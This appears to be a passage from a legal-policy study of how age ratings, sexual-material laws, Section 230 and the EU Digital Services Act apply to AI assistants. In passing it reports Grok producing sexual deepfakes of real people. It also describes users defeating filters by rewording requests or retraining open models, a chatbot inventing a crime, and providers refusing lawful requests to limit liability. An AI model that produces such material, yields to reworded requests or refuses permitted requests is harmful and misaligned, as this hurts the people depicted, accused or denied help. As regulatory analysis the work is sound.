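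Sampling real use measures what people actually receive, but the result depends on who the users are. If most of them are adults asking about spreadsheets, the sample contains little evidence about a 13-year-old who asks for something else. Sampling can also miss rare events. If the true rate of explicit replies is *p*, the chance of finding none in *n* random replies is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. That chance is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so a sample of 4,000 replies with no explicit ones is still consistent with a rate of about 1 in 1,300. Common Sense Media put ChatGPT's users at over a billion a week. At one reply each, that rate would mean about 750,000 explicit replies a week.

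Testing the default settings comes closest to how a parent first encounters the product, and another team can repeat the test. But an assistant with a memory changes with use. Common Sense Media's testers set up more than a dozen new teenage accounts, each linked to a parent's, and discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders on all of them. None of these accounts triggered an alert to the parent. The few alerts the testers received came from accounts on which they had been having such conversations for weeks. OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, though some of the test accounts had been linked for longer. Whether or not the delay explains the missing alerts, a label based on a new account may be wrong for the same account three months later.

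Defaults also differ by user. The testers registered other accounts to 19-year-olds and then wrote as young teenagers, in some cases giving their age as 13. After about 1,000 prompts over seven days, ChatGPT had not moved any of these accounts to the teenage version. By rating ChatGPT 13+ "with content restrictions", Apple acknowledges that some of the app's content may deserve a higher rating and that OpenAI controls who gets it. The accuracy of the 13+ rating therefore depends on how well OpenAI can tell teenagers from adults.

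Worst-case testing applies the reasoning used for San Andreas, whose label changed for every buyer because of one hidden scene. Without limits, it would put most capable assistants in the top category, because enough effort gets past most refusals, and the label would no longer help parents tell careful products from careless ones. It would help to count only what a teenager could get from an ordinary account in an hour of typing, and to ignore anything that requires altered software, as the ESRB did with Manhunt 2. The one-hour limit is arbitrary, as is the limit of one F-word in a PG-13 film.

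Testing the default teenage account together with this limited worst case would probably give parents the most useful label, but the label would apply only to the model tested. Apple forbids developers from adding features after approval that were not in the version it reviewed. It restated this rule in 2026 on the developer news page that opens with *Siri AI is now open to all developers*. But an assistant's model runs on the provider's servers, so its answers can change while the app on the phone stays the same. When OpenAI launched its teenage version in August, Common Sense Media had just finished a full round of tests and had to run the same prompts again.

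## Sexual material and the tests of share and capability

Age-check laws require companies to check users' ages, whereas an app store's age label leaves the decision to parents. Legislators have tied this duty to three different facts: how much of a site's material is sexual, whether a service publishes sexual material, and whether a tool can make it. They wrote the first two tests with pornography sites in mind and the third in response to AI.

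### A third of the material

Texas passed the best-known share test, HB 1181, in 2023. Under the current wording, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Publication and Creation of Material Harmful to Minors* (2026), a company must check ages if it "knowingly and intentionally publishes or distributes material" on a website and more than one-third of that material is sexual material harmful to minors. According to the law firm Orrick's summary, such material must appeal to a prurient interest in sex, depict sexual acts or body parts in a way that is patently offensive for minors, and lack serious value for minors when taken as a whole. A company that breaks the rule faces penalties of up to $10,000 a day, and up to $250,000 more if minors gain access to the material.

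The Supreme Court upheld the law by six votes to three in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025). Justice Thomas wrote for the majority that adults have a right to see such material but no right to avoid proving their age first. The Court considered the burden on adults incidental to protecting children, so it used intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to serve an important aim without burdening much more speech than necessary. In *Sable* and *Reno* the Court had used a stricter test, which requires the government to choose the least restrictive method that works. Justice Kagan argued in dissent for keeping that test, although she thought the Texas law might pass it.

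The majority accepted that Texas could reasonably treat sites with a higher proportion of sexual material as less suitable for children. It did not settle how to measure the one-third threshold, and the statute does not specify a unit. This rarely matters for pornography sites, which far exceed a third whether a court counts videos, pages or minutes. Kansas's 2024 law is more exact. It requires age checks when material harmful to minors appears on 25% or more of the web pages that people view on a site in a calendar month.

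Whether an AI assistant meets a threshold can depend on what is counted. Suppose an assistant that allows explicit writing sends a billion replies a day, of which 20 million are explicit. The explicit share is 2% by replies, or about 6% by words if explicit replies average 600 words and the others 200. Both figures are far below either state's threshold, yet the assistant sends more explicit stories in a day than most erotica sites will ever hold. A site with only 300 stories exceeds the Texas threshold if 101 of them are explicit.

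Counting pages gives a wider range of results. If only the website's 400 fixed pages count, such as the price list and the help articles, and none of them is explicit, the share is zero. If each conversation is a page, and 3 million of the day's 100 million conversations include something explicit, the share is 3%. If the chat window is one page that everyone uses, it receives 95% of the site's page views, and explicit material "appears on" it, the share under the Kansas rule is 95%.

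A regulator might instead count what the assistant could produce, since that does not depend on who happens to use it. The number of possible replies is too large to list, so someone has to choose which requests to try. The share is then

share = Σ *q*(*x*) · *e*(*x*),

where *q*(*x*) is the fraction of requests that are of type *x*, and *e*(*x*) is the chance that the assistant answers such a request with explicit material. If a tester sends 500 prompts, 200 of them asking for erotica, and the assistant complies with only those, the share is 40%. With 100 such prompts it is 20%. The assistant's behaviour, *e*, is identical in both tests, but one result is over the Texas threshold and the other is under the Kansas one. The tester's choice of *q* produced the difference.

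A website's material exists before anyone visits, so it makes sense to ask what fraction of it is sexual. An assistant produces material on request, so its sexual share depends on what else users ask for. A provider could lower that share by attracting more users who want help with spreadsheets. If it moved the same explicit writing to a separate website, the share there would be nearly 100%, so the share test gives companies a reason to keep erotica inside a general product.

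The one-third test still works for a chatbot that does little except sexual conversation, because its share is over a third on any sensible count. Even then, the state would have to show that a private reply to one person is material that the company "publishes or distributes". A provider that forbids explicit writing and trains its model to refuse would also have a good argument that it does not publish such material "intentionally".

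### Publication and the two Groks

According to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 covers services where users share content with one another, services that search more than one website or database, and services that publish pornographic images, video or audio. The Act does not set a minimum proportion for any of these activities. Pornography publishers must use "highly effective" age assurance. A chatbot falls outside the Act only if its users cannot reach each other through it, it does not search more than one website or database, and it cannot generate pornographic content.

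Most leading assistants search the web and so fall under the Act, but its duties on illegal content do not cover everything they produce. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that those duties apply to what users share with each other and to what people encounter in search results. They do not apply to a picture that a chatbot generates without searching and that nobody but the user can see through the service. The provider then has a duty only if the picture is pornographic, and that duty is to keep children from seeing it.

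The Act's age-check duty does not cover pornographic content that consists only of text, which is why Ofcom lists images, video and audio. The explicit story in the running example therefore needs no age check in Britain. If the assistant read the same story aloud in a sexual voice, it would probably be producing pornographic audio, and the provider would need an age check.

The limits of the Act became a public issue in January 2026. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on the social network X and also runs as a separate app and website. People were using the account to make and share sexual deepfakes of real people, including children. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and, on 12 January, opened a formal investigation into whether X had assessed the risk properly and removed the images quickly.

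Ofcom did not open the same investigation into the standalone Grok app. On X, a user asks the Grok account for a picture and other users see the result, so the picture is user-generated content and X's duties on illegal content apply. In the standalone app, the user receives the picture privately. It may be equally illegal, but the Act gave Ofcom no power to investigate its creation there. Ofcom could only consider whether xAI had proper age checks for pornography, which would have kept children from using the tool but would not have protected the women depicted.

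The rule also exempts a chatbot that "cannot" generate pornography from the age-check duty, but few assistants that make pictures could pass that test against a determined user. In its explanation, Ofcom does not say how often a filter must fail before the provider counts as publishing pornography.

Companion services are easier cases. Ofcom investigated the age checks of Novi Ltd, whose character chatbot had nearly 6.5 million monthly users worldwide and between 100,000 and 300,000 in Britain, according to SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* (2026). Novi introduced age checks, and Ofcom closed the case in July without findings, according to *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, a tracker by the law firm Reed Smith. The tracker shows no decision in the X case between mid-April and the end of October 2026.

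### What Britain has done since February

On 16 February 2026 the government announced that it would extend duties on illegal content to chatbot providers. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) reported that ministers planned to amend the Crime and Policing Bill so that providers outside the Online Safety Act would have to protect their users from such content.

Parliament has since passed the bill as the Crime and Policing Act 2026, but this does not seem to have settled the matter, because Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty in it on providers of general-purpose models. According to Reed Smith, Ofcom advised in October against adding AI chatbot content to the Online Safety Act's list of content harmful to children, because new legislation might deal with it. The government had announced in June that it would bar under-18s from "romantic companion" chatbots.

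The law on users moved faster. Since 6 February 2026 it has been a crime in England and Wales to create, or ask for, an intimate image of an adult without that person's consent or a reasonable belief in it. Magistrates' courts hear these cases (Bailie, 2026, *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*). The offence applies to the person who types the request, wherever the chatbot runs, so it covers the private use of Grok that Ofcom could not reach. It is hard to detect when someone makes a deepfake and shows nobody, because the only record is on the provider's servers.

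Ofcom has also told certain higher-risk platforms to use hash matching, which compares uploads with a database of known images. This slows the spread of a picture that a victim has already reported, but it cannot recognise one that an assistant has just generated.

Cody Rei-Anderson, a lecturer in law and technology, doubts that extending the Act would work. In *Grokking the Online Safety Act*, Rei-Anderson (2026) argues that "loophole" understates the problem, because Parliament built the Act around limiting the spread of content. For example, platforms must assess how "easily, quickly and widely" users can disseminate content, but a private reply does not spread. It is also unclear how a provider could meet such a duty in private chats without monitoring them, which would reduce users' privacy, or how a library of downloadable models could check each model for possible illegal output.

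These objections are strong against a simple extension, but they do not show that a provider's duty has to depend on whether a picture spreads. A legislature could instead require the provider to build reasonable safeguards into the tool. The provider would have to do some testing and filtering, but no one would have to judge who else saw the picture. Texas and the European Union have both written such rules.

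### Texas and tools for making sexual images

Texas added its rule in 2025 with *H.B. No. 581*, which defines "artificial sexual material harmful to minors" as computer-generated sexual material, made or altered with AI or other software, in which a viewer could recognise an actual person by face, likeness or another feature such as a birthmark. A company whose website has a publicly accessible tool for creating such material must verify that users are adults by checking an identity document or records such as financial transactions. It must also ensure that anyone whose face or body the tool uses is an adult and has consented.

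This rule sets no minimum share, so a website with one such tool is covered however much other content it has. But the phrase "tool for creating" is ambiguous. It could cover only tools designed or offered for that purpose, such as nudification apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes, or it could cover any tool that can do the job, including photo editors and every assistant that alters pictures.

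The exception largely removes that difficulty. A company is exempt from both duties if its terms of use prohibit making this material and it takes "affirmative steps" to limit it by technical means. Users must acknowledge the terms before they get access. The steps can include training the software to identify sexual material, filtering results before users see them, removing explicit pictures from the training data, or providing effective reporting tools.

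The exception requires a company to take steps to limit the material but sets no standard for how well they must work, so a provider with a clear prohibition and a mediocre filter seems to qualify even if the filter fails often. Most big providers could meet these conditions with the measures they already have. In practice, this leaves the duties on companies that make no effort, which are probably the ones the legislature had in mind.

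The age-check duty is worded inconsistently, which matters for written erotica. It applies to websites with tools for "artificial" sexual material, and to anyone who offers an application for creating "sexual material harmful to minors", without the word "artificial". Read literally, the second part does not require the material to depict a real person, so it could cover a phone app that invents sexual scenes. The consent section of the same law uses "artificial" in both places, which suggests that the omission here was a mistake. The omission may have little effect, because a provider that prohibits and filters sexual images of real people is exempt from the whole age-check rule for tools, even if it allows erotica about invented people.

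In Texas, a provider with ordinary safeguards need not check the user's age before generating the explicit story about two invented adults. Its product falls far below the one-third threshold in the 2023 test and falls under the exception to the 2025 test.

### The European ban

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the European Union's AI Act to forbid AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without explicit consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

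Legislators had to avoid banning every image generator, since almost any of them can produce such a picture. They therefore limited the ban on selling a system to two situations. In one, producing the material is the system's intended purpose, which covers nudification apps. The other catches general-purpose systems, and both of its conditions have to hold:

- The system's design, training, capabilities or features make the material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without requiring significant technical modification".
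- The system lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards" that reliably prevent it and correct the misuse that people observe or report.

Capability alone is therefore lawful, and the regulation's preamble confirms that companies may develop it. A provider breaks the rule when its system has the capability and its safeguards are inadequate. According to the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Providers must also plan for foreseeable attempts to get around the safeguards. Rewording a request until the assistant produces the material does not modify the system, so providers cannot use the excuse that protected the publisher of Manhunt 2.

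Suppose a regulator sends an assistant 1,000 differently worded requests to undress the person in a photograph, and three succeed. If the same three wordings work again the next day, the outcome is reproducible and the provider should fix the problem. If they work only once in many tries, the case is less clear. At a failure rate of 0.3%, a million attempts would still produce about 3,000 pictures. The regulation gives no acceptable rate, but because providers are judged against the state of the art, the acceptable rate should fall as competitors improve their filters.

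Texas and the EU both reward safeguards, but the Texas exception requires a company to have them, while the EU test requires them to work. A provider that fails the EU test must take the system off the European market. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. The limit for large companies is the higher figure. Jarovsky (2026) points out in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that for small and medium-sized companies it is the lower one. A nudification app with a turnover of €1 million a year would face a fine of at most €70,000, so removing the app will probably matter more than fining its maker. The Commission has already asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they are doing to keep such apps off their services.

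Open models, which anyone can download and run, are the hardest case. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a group that studies automated systems, warned in April, before legislators settled the final text, that a ban could go too far for such models. It wanted to protect providers who take reasonable precautions, even when a user gets around them. The final text partly does this by requiring only safeguards that are reasonable for the particular system and by making regulators take an open release into account when they judge what a provider should correct. But a developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, and users can cheaply retrain some models to remove their refusals. An open developer's risk will depend on whether such retraining counts as a "significant technical modification". The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

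The ban on using a system is narrower because it applies only to a deployer who intends to make the prohibited material. The AI Act does not count people who use a system privately as deployers, so national criminal law has to deal with them.

### OpenAI's adult mode

OpenAI's plan to allow explicit writing in ChatGPT shows how little these rules cover such a feature in a mainstream assistant. *Dating chatbot expert* (O'Brien, 2025) reported that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would soon allow "erotica for verified adults". OpenAI first planned the release for December, then for early 2026, and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes the decision to pressure from those groups, citing the Financial Times. OpenAI said it wanted to study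 the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding on a product, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026).

The technology site Parameter (2026) reported that the mode would have allowed explicit text but not explicit pictures, audio or video. If so, it would have stayed outside every rule described above. The British age check does not apply to text alone, and the European ban concerns realistic depictions of identifiable people. In Texas, erotica would have had to make up more than a third of ChatGPT's material, however a court measured that, and the exception in HB 581 was available. OpenAI could therefore have dropped its promise to verify users' ages without breaking these laws. Some American states have separate laws on companion chatbots, which might have applied if the mode had become romantic.

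### What each trigger misses and whom it burdens

The table applies the rules to an assistant with ordinary safeguards, where 2% of all replies are explicit. It omits the Texas one-third test, which the assistant does not meet for any of these outputs.

| What the assistant produces | Texas HB 581 | Britain's Online Safety Act | EU ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit story about invented adults | Exempt | Not covered | Not covered |
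| The same story as sexual audio | Exempt | Age check, probably | Not covered |
| Realistic explicit picture of an invented adult | Exempt | Age check | Not covered |
| Explicit picture of a real woman without her consent | Exempt | Age check, and illegal-content duties if users can share it | Banned if safeguards are inadequate |

To cover this assistant with the share test, Texas would have to lower the threshold below 2%. Every user would then have to prove their age to get any reply, which would put 980 million other answers a day behind the check in order to restrict 20 million explicit ones. A 16-year-old would lose homework help as well as erotica. The Court in *Paxton* accepted the burden on adults at sites where sexual material is a large part of the content. Its reasoning would be much harder to apply to a product that people mostly use for something else, because checking age only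 for explicit requests would protect children with a small fraction of the burden.

The British trigger burdens less speech because it excludes written material. That protects novels and frank writing about sexual health from age checks, but it also lets a 13-year-old lawfully receive the explicit story if the provider chooses to send it. Parliament could remove the exclusion for chatbots and keep it for books. It would then need to explain why a paragraph written by an assistant requires an age check when the same paragraph in a book does not. The best justification is that the assistant will continue the scene in whatever direction a child asks, which a book cannot do.

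Capability tests avoid both problems when the material has no lawful audience. Nobody has a right to see a sexual deepfake of a woman who did not agree to it, so a rule that makes providers block it takes nothing legitimate from other adults if the blocking is accurate. Erotica is different because adults may lawfully read it. A law requiring safeguards against a model's ability to write sex scenes would push providers to refuse everyone, which is the total ban the Court rejected for telephone messages in *Sable*.

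Even the narrow version can lead providers to refuse lawful requests. The European legislators tried to limit this by exempting cartoonish pictures, nudes that show no identifiable person, edits that do not make a picture more revealing, and clothing and medical applications where the person has consented. The law also allows a woman to have a nude portrait made from her own photograph. But the provider of a general-purpose assistant can't easily tell whether the person asking is the woman in the photograph or someone who copied it from her social media page, and the simplest way to comply is to refuse both.

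## Platform liability and the question of who made the content

The Texas and European rules on deepfakes put duties on the company that offers the tool, so a regulator can enforce them without deciding who made a particular picture. Liability for harmful content, however, usually depends on who made it. An author is legally responsible for what it writes, while a host, meaning a service that stores or carries content supplied by others, is partly protected from liability. For example, if an American newspaper prints a false story that a man is a thief, he can sue the newspaper, but if a stranger posts the same story on a social network, he can usually sue only the stranger.

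An AI assistant fits neither role well. When the woman in the running example asks whether to take two blood-pressure pills, neither a third party nor an employee of the provider has written the reply. How courts resolve this affects more than damages, because the American shield for hosts also overrides inconsistent state law. If assistants had that shield, states would struggle to enforce many rules on medical or financial answers, even if legislators had classified them carefully.

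### Section 230

The American rule grew out of a dispute over a message board. In 1994 an anonymous user of Prodigy, an early online service, accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud, and the brokerage sued Prodigy. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York court treated Prodigy as the publisher of the messages because it had content rules, software that screened for offensive words and board leaders who could delete posts. A rival service that did not review its boards had won a similar case four years earlier, so the safest policy for an online service was to moderate nothing.

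Congress removed that incentive in 1996 with Section 230, part of the same statute whose indecency provisions the Supreme Court struck down in *Reno*. The core sentence of the section, which the U.S. Code titles *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, bars courts from treating the provider of an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that came from "another information content provider". A separate clause protects services that remove material in good faith. The immunity does not cover federal crimes, intellectual property claims or certain claims about sex trafficking.

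Under *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an American host can leave a libel online after learning of it and still have immunity. Days after the Oklahoma City bombing, someone posted advertisements on America Online for T-shirts joking about the attack and listed the phone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with them. Zeran received death threats and asked the company to take the posts down, but new ones kept appearing. He argued that the company became liable once it knew about the posts. A federal appeals court disagreed, reasoning that if complaints could make a service liable, it would delete whatever anyone complained about.

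### Responsible "in whole or in part"

A service has no immunity under Section 230 for content it helped to make. The statute defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" online. A post can therefore legally have more than one author, possibly including the service that displays it.

The leading case on partial responsibility is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). Housing groups sued a website that matched people looking for shared housing, alleging discrimination. The website made users choose from set answers about their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, then filtered listings by those answers. The appeals court denied immunity for the compulsory questions and the filtering because the website had contributed materially to the alleged discrimination. It granted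 immunity for a box where users could add comments in their own words.

The judges added that an ordinary search engine does not become an author when someone uses it to look for a "white roommate", and that close cases should be decided in the website's favor. Roommates.com eventually won on different grounds in 2012, when the same court decided that the housing law did not cover the choice of a roommate. The material contribution test remained in use after the dispute, and a court would probably apply it to an AI assistant.

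### The immunity and composed answers

The best precedent for an AI provider is *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016). A man searched for his name on Google and found a snippet that seemed to connect him with a case of indecency with a child. Google's software had built the snippet by running the end of one case summary into the start of the next. No human source had made the connection, but a federal appeals court gave Google immunity because the software had only trimmed and displayed other people's text.

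A provider could say that its model does the same thing on a larger scale. The model learned from text that others wrote, and it produces nothing until a user types a request. The statute's definition of a protected service also gives this argument some support, because it includes companies whose software can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", which fairly describes a chatbot summarising the web.

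That definition only identifies who can claim the immunity. The information must still come from someone else, and the same company can host one paragraph and write the next. At the Supreme Court's 2023 hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google*, Justice Gorsuch remarked that AI that generates poetry or polemics goes beyond picking and digesting content, and suggested that Section 230 would not protect it. The Court decided the case without ruling on the point. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have also said that it does not cover generative AI, although courts give little weight to what legislators say decades after a vote.

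The argument that a model's output is third-party content because the model was trained on other people's writing is weak. Novelists also learn to write from other people's books, and nobody could name the other "content provider" behind a typical sentence from a model. AI providers also take nearly the opposite position in copyright suits, where they defend training by arguing that their models produce new text and do not just copy.

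The user's prompt is a better argument for immunity, because sometimes the user does supply the unlawful part. Suppose a man pastes in a letter that falsely calls his neighbour a thief. If he asks the assistant to fix the spelling or translate the letter into Spanish, the accusation is his, and the provider has a good claim to immunity. If he asks for a more forceful version and the assistant adds that she stole from a church, the provider has contributed the most serious part of the accusation. If he instead gives only her name and asks what she does for a living, and the assistant falsely replies that she is a convicted thief, the accusation comes entirely from the assistant.

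With web search, an AI product can also give a false answer when every source is accurate. In 2025 Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google over an AI summary that wrongly described the company as a defendant in a suit by the state's attorney general. Google can cite *O'Kroley*, but the snippet in that case used only words from the page, whereas Google's model composed the sentence about Wolf River.

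The material contribution test would give different results for the three requests from the woman's evening. She asked for the explicit scene, so if a state objected to its explicitness, the provider could say that she supplied the offending element. Her question about the pills mentioned a missed dose, but the advice on whether two tablets were safe came entirely from the model. The same is true of the pension answer unless the assistant only quotes someone else's recommendation.

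The practical consequences also give arguments both for and against immunity. Zeran could in principle have sued whoever posted the advertisements, but if an assistant invents an accusation and its provider is immune, the person accused has nobody to sue. Yet a provider cannot read billions of replies in advance, and if it were fully liable for each one, it might refuse most questions about illness or named people. That seems a good reason for Congress to write a limited protection, perhaps for providers with reasonable safeguards, but it is a poor reason to ignore the word "another" in the existing statute.

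### Rulings and bills since 2025

In May 2025, a Georgia court decided *Walters v. OpenAI* under ordinary defamation law. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely said that the suit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. The court ruled for OpenAI because ChatGPT's warnings about errors meant that a reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the statement as fact, the journalist had not believed it, and Walters had not shown negligence or damage. A provider can therefore win even when it is treated as the author of the output. It may do less well when the user believes the answer and acts on it, for example by changing how they take a medicine.

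Federal appeals courts disagree on the related question of whether a platform is the author of its algorithm's recommendations. *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) concerned a ten-year-old girl who died after TikTok showed her videos of a dangerous challenge. The court held that the recommendations were TikTok's own expression, so the immunity did not cover them. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), another court gave Facebook immunity for how its algorithm ranked extremist posts. Even the second ruling is of limited use to an AI provider, because people wrote the posts that Facebook ranked.

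In 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed removing Section 230 immunity for claims about a service's own generative AI. The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley introduced with Senator Dick Durbin in September 2025, would instead define AI systems as products and let injured people and state attorneys general sue over defective design or missing warnings. Plaintiffs suing on those grounds would not need to argue about who wrote the AI's output.

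Other bills would end Section 230 altogether after a fixed date. Repeal would not make every host liable. In *Section 230*, a Congressional Research Service overview, Brannon and Holmes (2024) concluded that the First Amendment might still block some claims over decisions to carry or remove other people's speech, though it would probably protect services less than the immunity does now.

Under a California law that took effect in January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The company can still dispute causation or fault in the usual ways.

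### ChatGPT as a search engine in the European Union

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) defines a host as a service that stores information provided by users at their request. A European host is not liable for illegal content it does not know about, but, unlike America Online, it must act quickly once it knows. An online platform is a host that also spreads its users' content to the public. The DSA lists online search engines separately and leaves unclear whether they are hosts.

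An online platform or search engine becomes "very large" (a VLOP or VLOSE, respectively) when it reaches 45 million average monthly users in the EU, and the European Commission then supervises it directly. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, a status only Google Search and Microsoft's Bing had held before. The Commission's *List of designated VLOPs and VLOSEs* lists ChatGPT with 159.1 million monthly users, compared with 119 million for Bing and 364 million for Google Search. OpenAI supplied the ChatGPT figure, which covers the six months to March 2026, according to Search Engine Journal.

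*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) points out that the 159.1 million are users of ChatGPT's search function, not everyone who chats with it. The same count was 120.4 million for the six months to September 2025.

The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* allows four months from notification for compliance, "i.e. by January 2027". Press reports gave earlier deadlines. Stanciuc (2026), in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, gave the end of November, which is a month too early, and PPC Land (2026) gave the end of December, which is four months from the announcement.

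#### How a chatbot meets the definition

The DSA defines an online search engine as a service that lets users search "in principle, all websites" with a query on any subject and "returns results in any format". Because any format qualifies, an answer in prose can count as a search result. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued six months before the designation that requiring a list of links would put form over function. The preamble to the EU's AI Act supports that reading by describing a chatbot that searches the web and merges what it finds into a single answer.

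*ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) reports that ChatGPT automatically determines when a question needs the live web and that OpenAI did not contest the classification. The law firm Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* (2026) concludes that what a service does matters more than its label, so other assistants with web search will probably be treated the same way once they have enough users.

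Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, would go further and count ChatGPT as a search engine even when it does not search. They argue that training compresses much of the internet into the model, and that answering from the model serves the same need as looking something up. This stretches the definition too far, because a model that answers from memory is not searching any websites, and an encyclopedia serves the same need without being a search engine. The DSA also counts a search engine's users by their exposure to "information indexed and presented", which Lorente and Gardhouse concede is awkward for a model without an index.

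#### Which part of ChatGPT the designation covers

The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service", according to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026). It had not published the decision by 6 November, so the scope of the designation is uncertain. Vermeulen and Lemoine write that the decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026), which draws on reporting by Politico, describes the decision as covering retrieval but not conversation. A request for the names of candidates in a local election should fall under the DSA, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not.

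On Stan's reading, the status of an answer depends on whether ChatGPT searches the web to produce it. Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that it does so for 46% of prompts, which would leave more than half of answers outside the designation. The designation covers the reply to the woman's question about her pills if ChatGPT runs a search, but it may not cover a reply produced without one, even if the wording is almost the same. OpenAI could also change how many answers are covered by changing how often the model searches.

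Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest a way round this. Very large services must assess risks from their "related systems" as well as from the service itself, and the chat function might count as one. This interpretation seems more workable, since the same model writes answers with and without search, and an auditor could hardly examine how it handles health questions only when it searches. Under either interpretation, the designation is an early example for regulators of attaching a legal status to one function of an assistant.

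Before the designation, Joan Barata, a lawyer who works on freedom of expression, objected that only some features of ChatGPT are search in the strict sense, as Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA. What Does That Mean?* reported. That is accurate as a description of the product, but it would defeat the designation only if a service had to be a search engine and nothing else.

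#### Why not a platform

Reddit and Roblox were designated as platforms on the same day because their users spread content to the public. Most ChatGPT conversations are private, so the platform definition fits them badly. In Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*, an unnamed Commission source had said that ChatGPT was like a search engine because it can send people to websites. The source added that the conclusion would have been different for a chatbot built into a social network, as Grok is.

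Stan argues that calling ChatGPT a platform would also have benefited OpenAI. Platform law protects companies from liability for what their users upload, so the label would have implied that the model's answers were third-party material. The Commission has not given this as a reason for not doing so, and the legal effect would have been smaller than Stan's argument suggests. The DSA shields a host only for information that a user provided, so designation as a platform would not have turned the model's own sentences into user content, although OpenAI's lawyers would almost certainly have cited it.

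ChatGPT partly resembles a platform, because users can build customised versions, called custom GPTs, and share them. Partly for that reason, Lorente and Gardhouse wanted the Commission to treat ChatGPT as a hybrid of search engine and platform, but they note that nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people use custom GPTs. The Commission had a declared user figure above 45 million only for search, which may explain its choice of label better than any theory about who made the content.

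#### Duties made for ranked lists

The new status requires OpenAI to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to minors and to users' physical and mental well-being, and to pay for independent audits. Researchers can request data, and fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. These rules do not make OpenAI liable to a particular user for a particular answer.

Some duties were written with ranked results in mind. A very large service with a recommender system must offer at least one option that does not rely on profiling the user. Olaizola Rosenblat thinks ChatGPT's memory across sessions counts as profiling, so a switch that turns it off might be enough to comply. But a user can reveal her job, location and health problems in a single conversation, and the assistant will shape its next answer around them. It is unclear what a reply without profiling would look like in the middle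 of a conversation.

Advertising is an easier fit. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT across 31 European markets a week before the designation, and it must now publish a repository of them. Advertisers give OpenAI "context hints" describing the conversations they want their ads to appear beside. If the repository included those hints, anyone could see whether a company had asked to advertise beside conversations in which people describe their symptoms. Olaizola Rosenblat expects that OpenAI may resist, since the DSA requires disclosure of how advertisers target groups of people, whereas hints target topics.

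### Speech or product

If the provider is the author, its next defence in the United States is that the First Amendment protects the answer as speech. Plaintiffs usually reply that the assistant is a defective product. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) was the first prominent case to test both positions.

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversation with fictional characters on the companion app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker and Google, where engineers had developed the underlying technology. The companies asked the court to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds, not under Section 230.

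In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She accepted that Character Technologies could assert its users' right to receive speech, much as a beer seller had been allowed to challenge a law on behalf of young male customers. But she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. In her view, the companies had compared it with video games and social media without explaining why a language model's words were expressive.

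Judge Conway drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Barrett about content moderation. If a company writes an algorithm to remove posts that support a certain position, the algorithm carries out a human choice about what to say. If the company instead tells an AI tool to remove whatever is "hateful" and leaves the model to determine what that means, it is less clear that any person has made an expressive choice. Judge Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like the second situation.

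Critics attacked the ruling at once. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, from the free-speech group FIRE, calls its First Amendment analysis cursory. Law professor Eric Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* calls it plainly wrong, because strings of words are speech by definition and the only open issue is who is speaking. Goldman also notes that because the companies relied only on listeners' rights, they never had to say whether they were publishing the chatbot's words, so they could still deny being the publisher if someone sued them for defamation.

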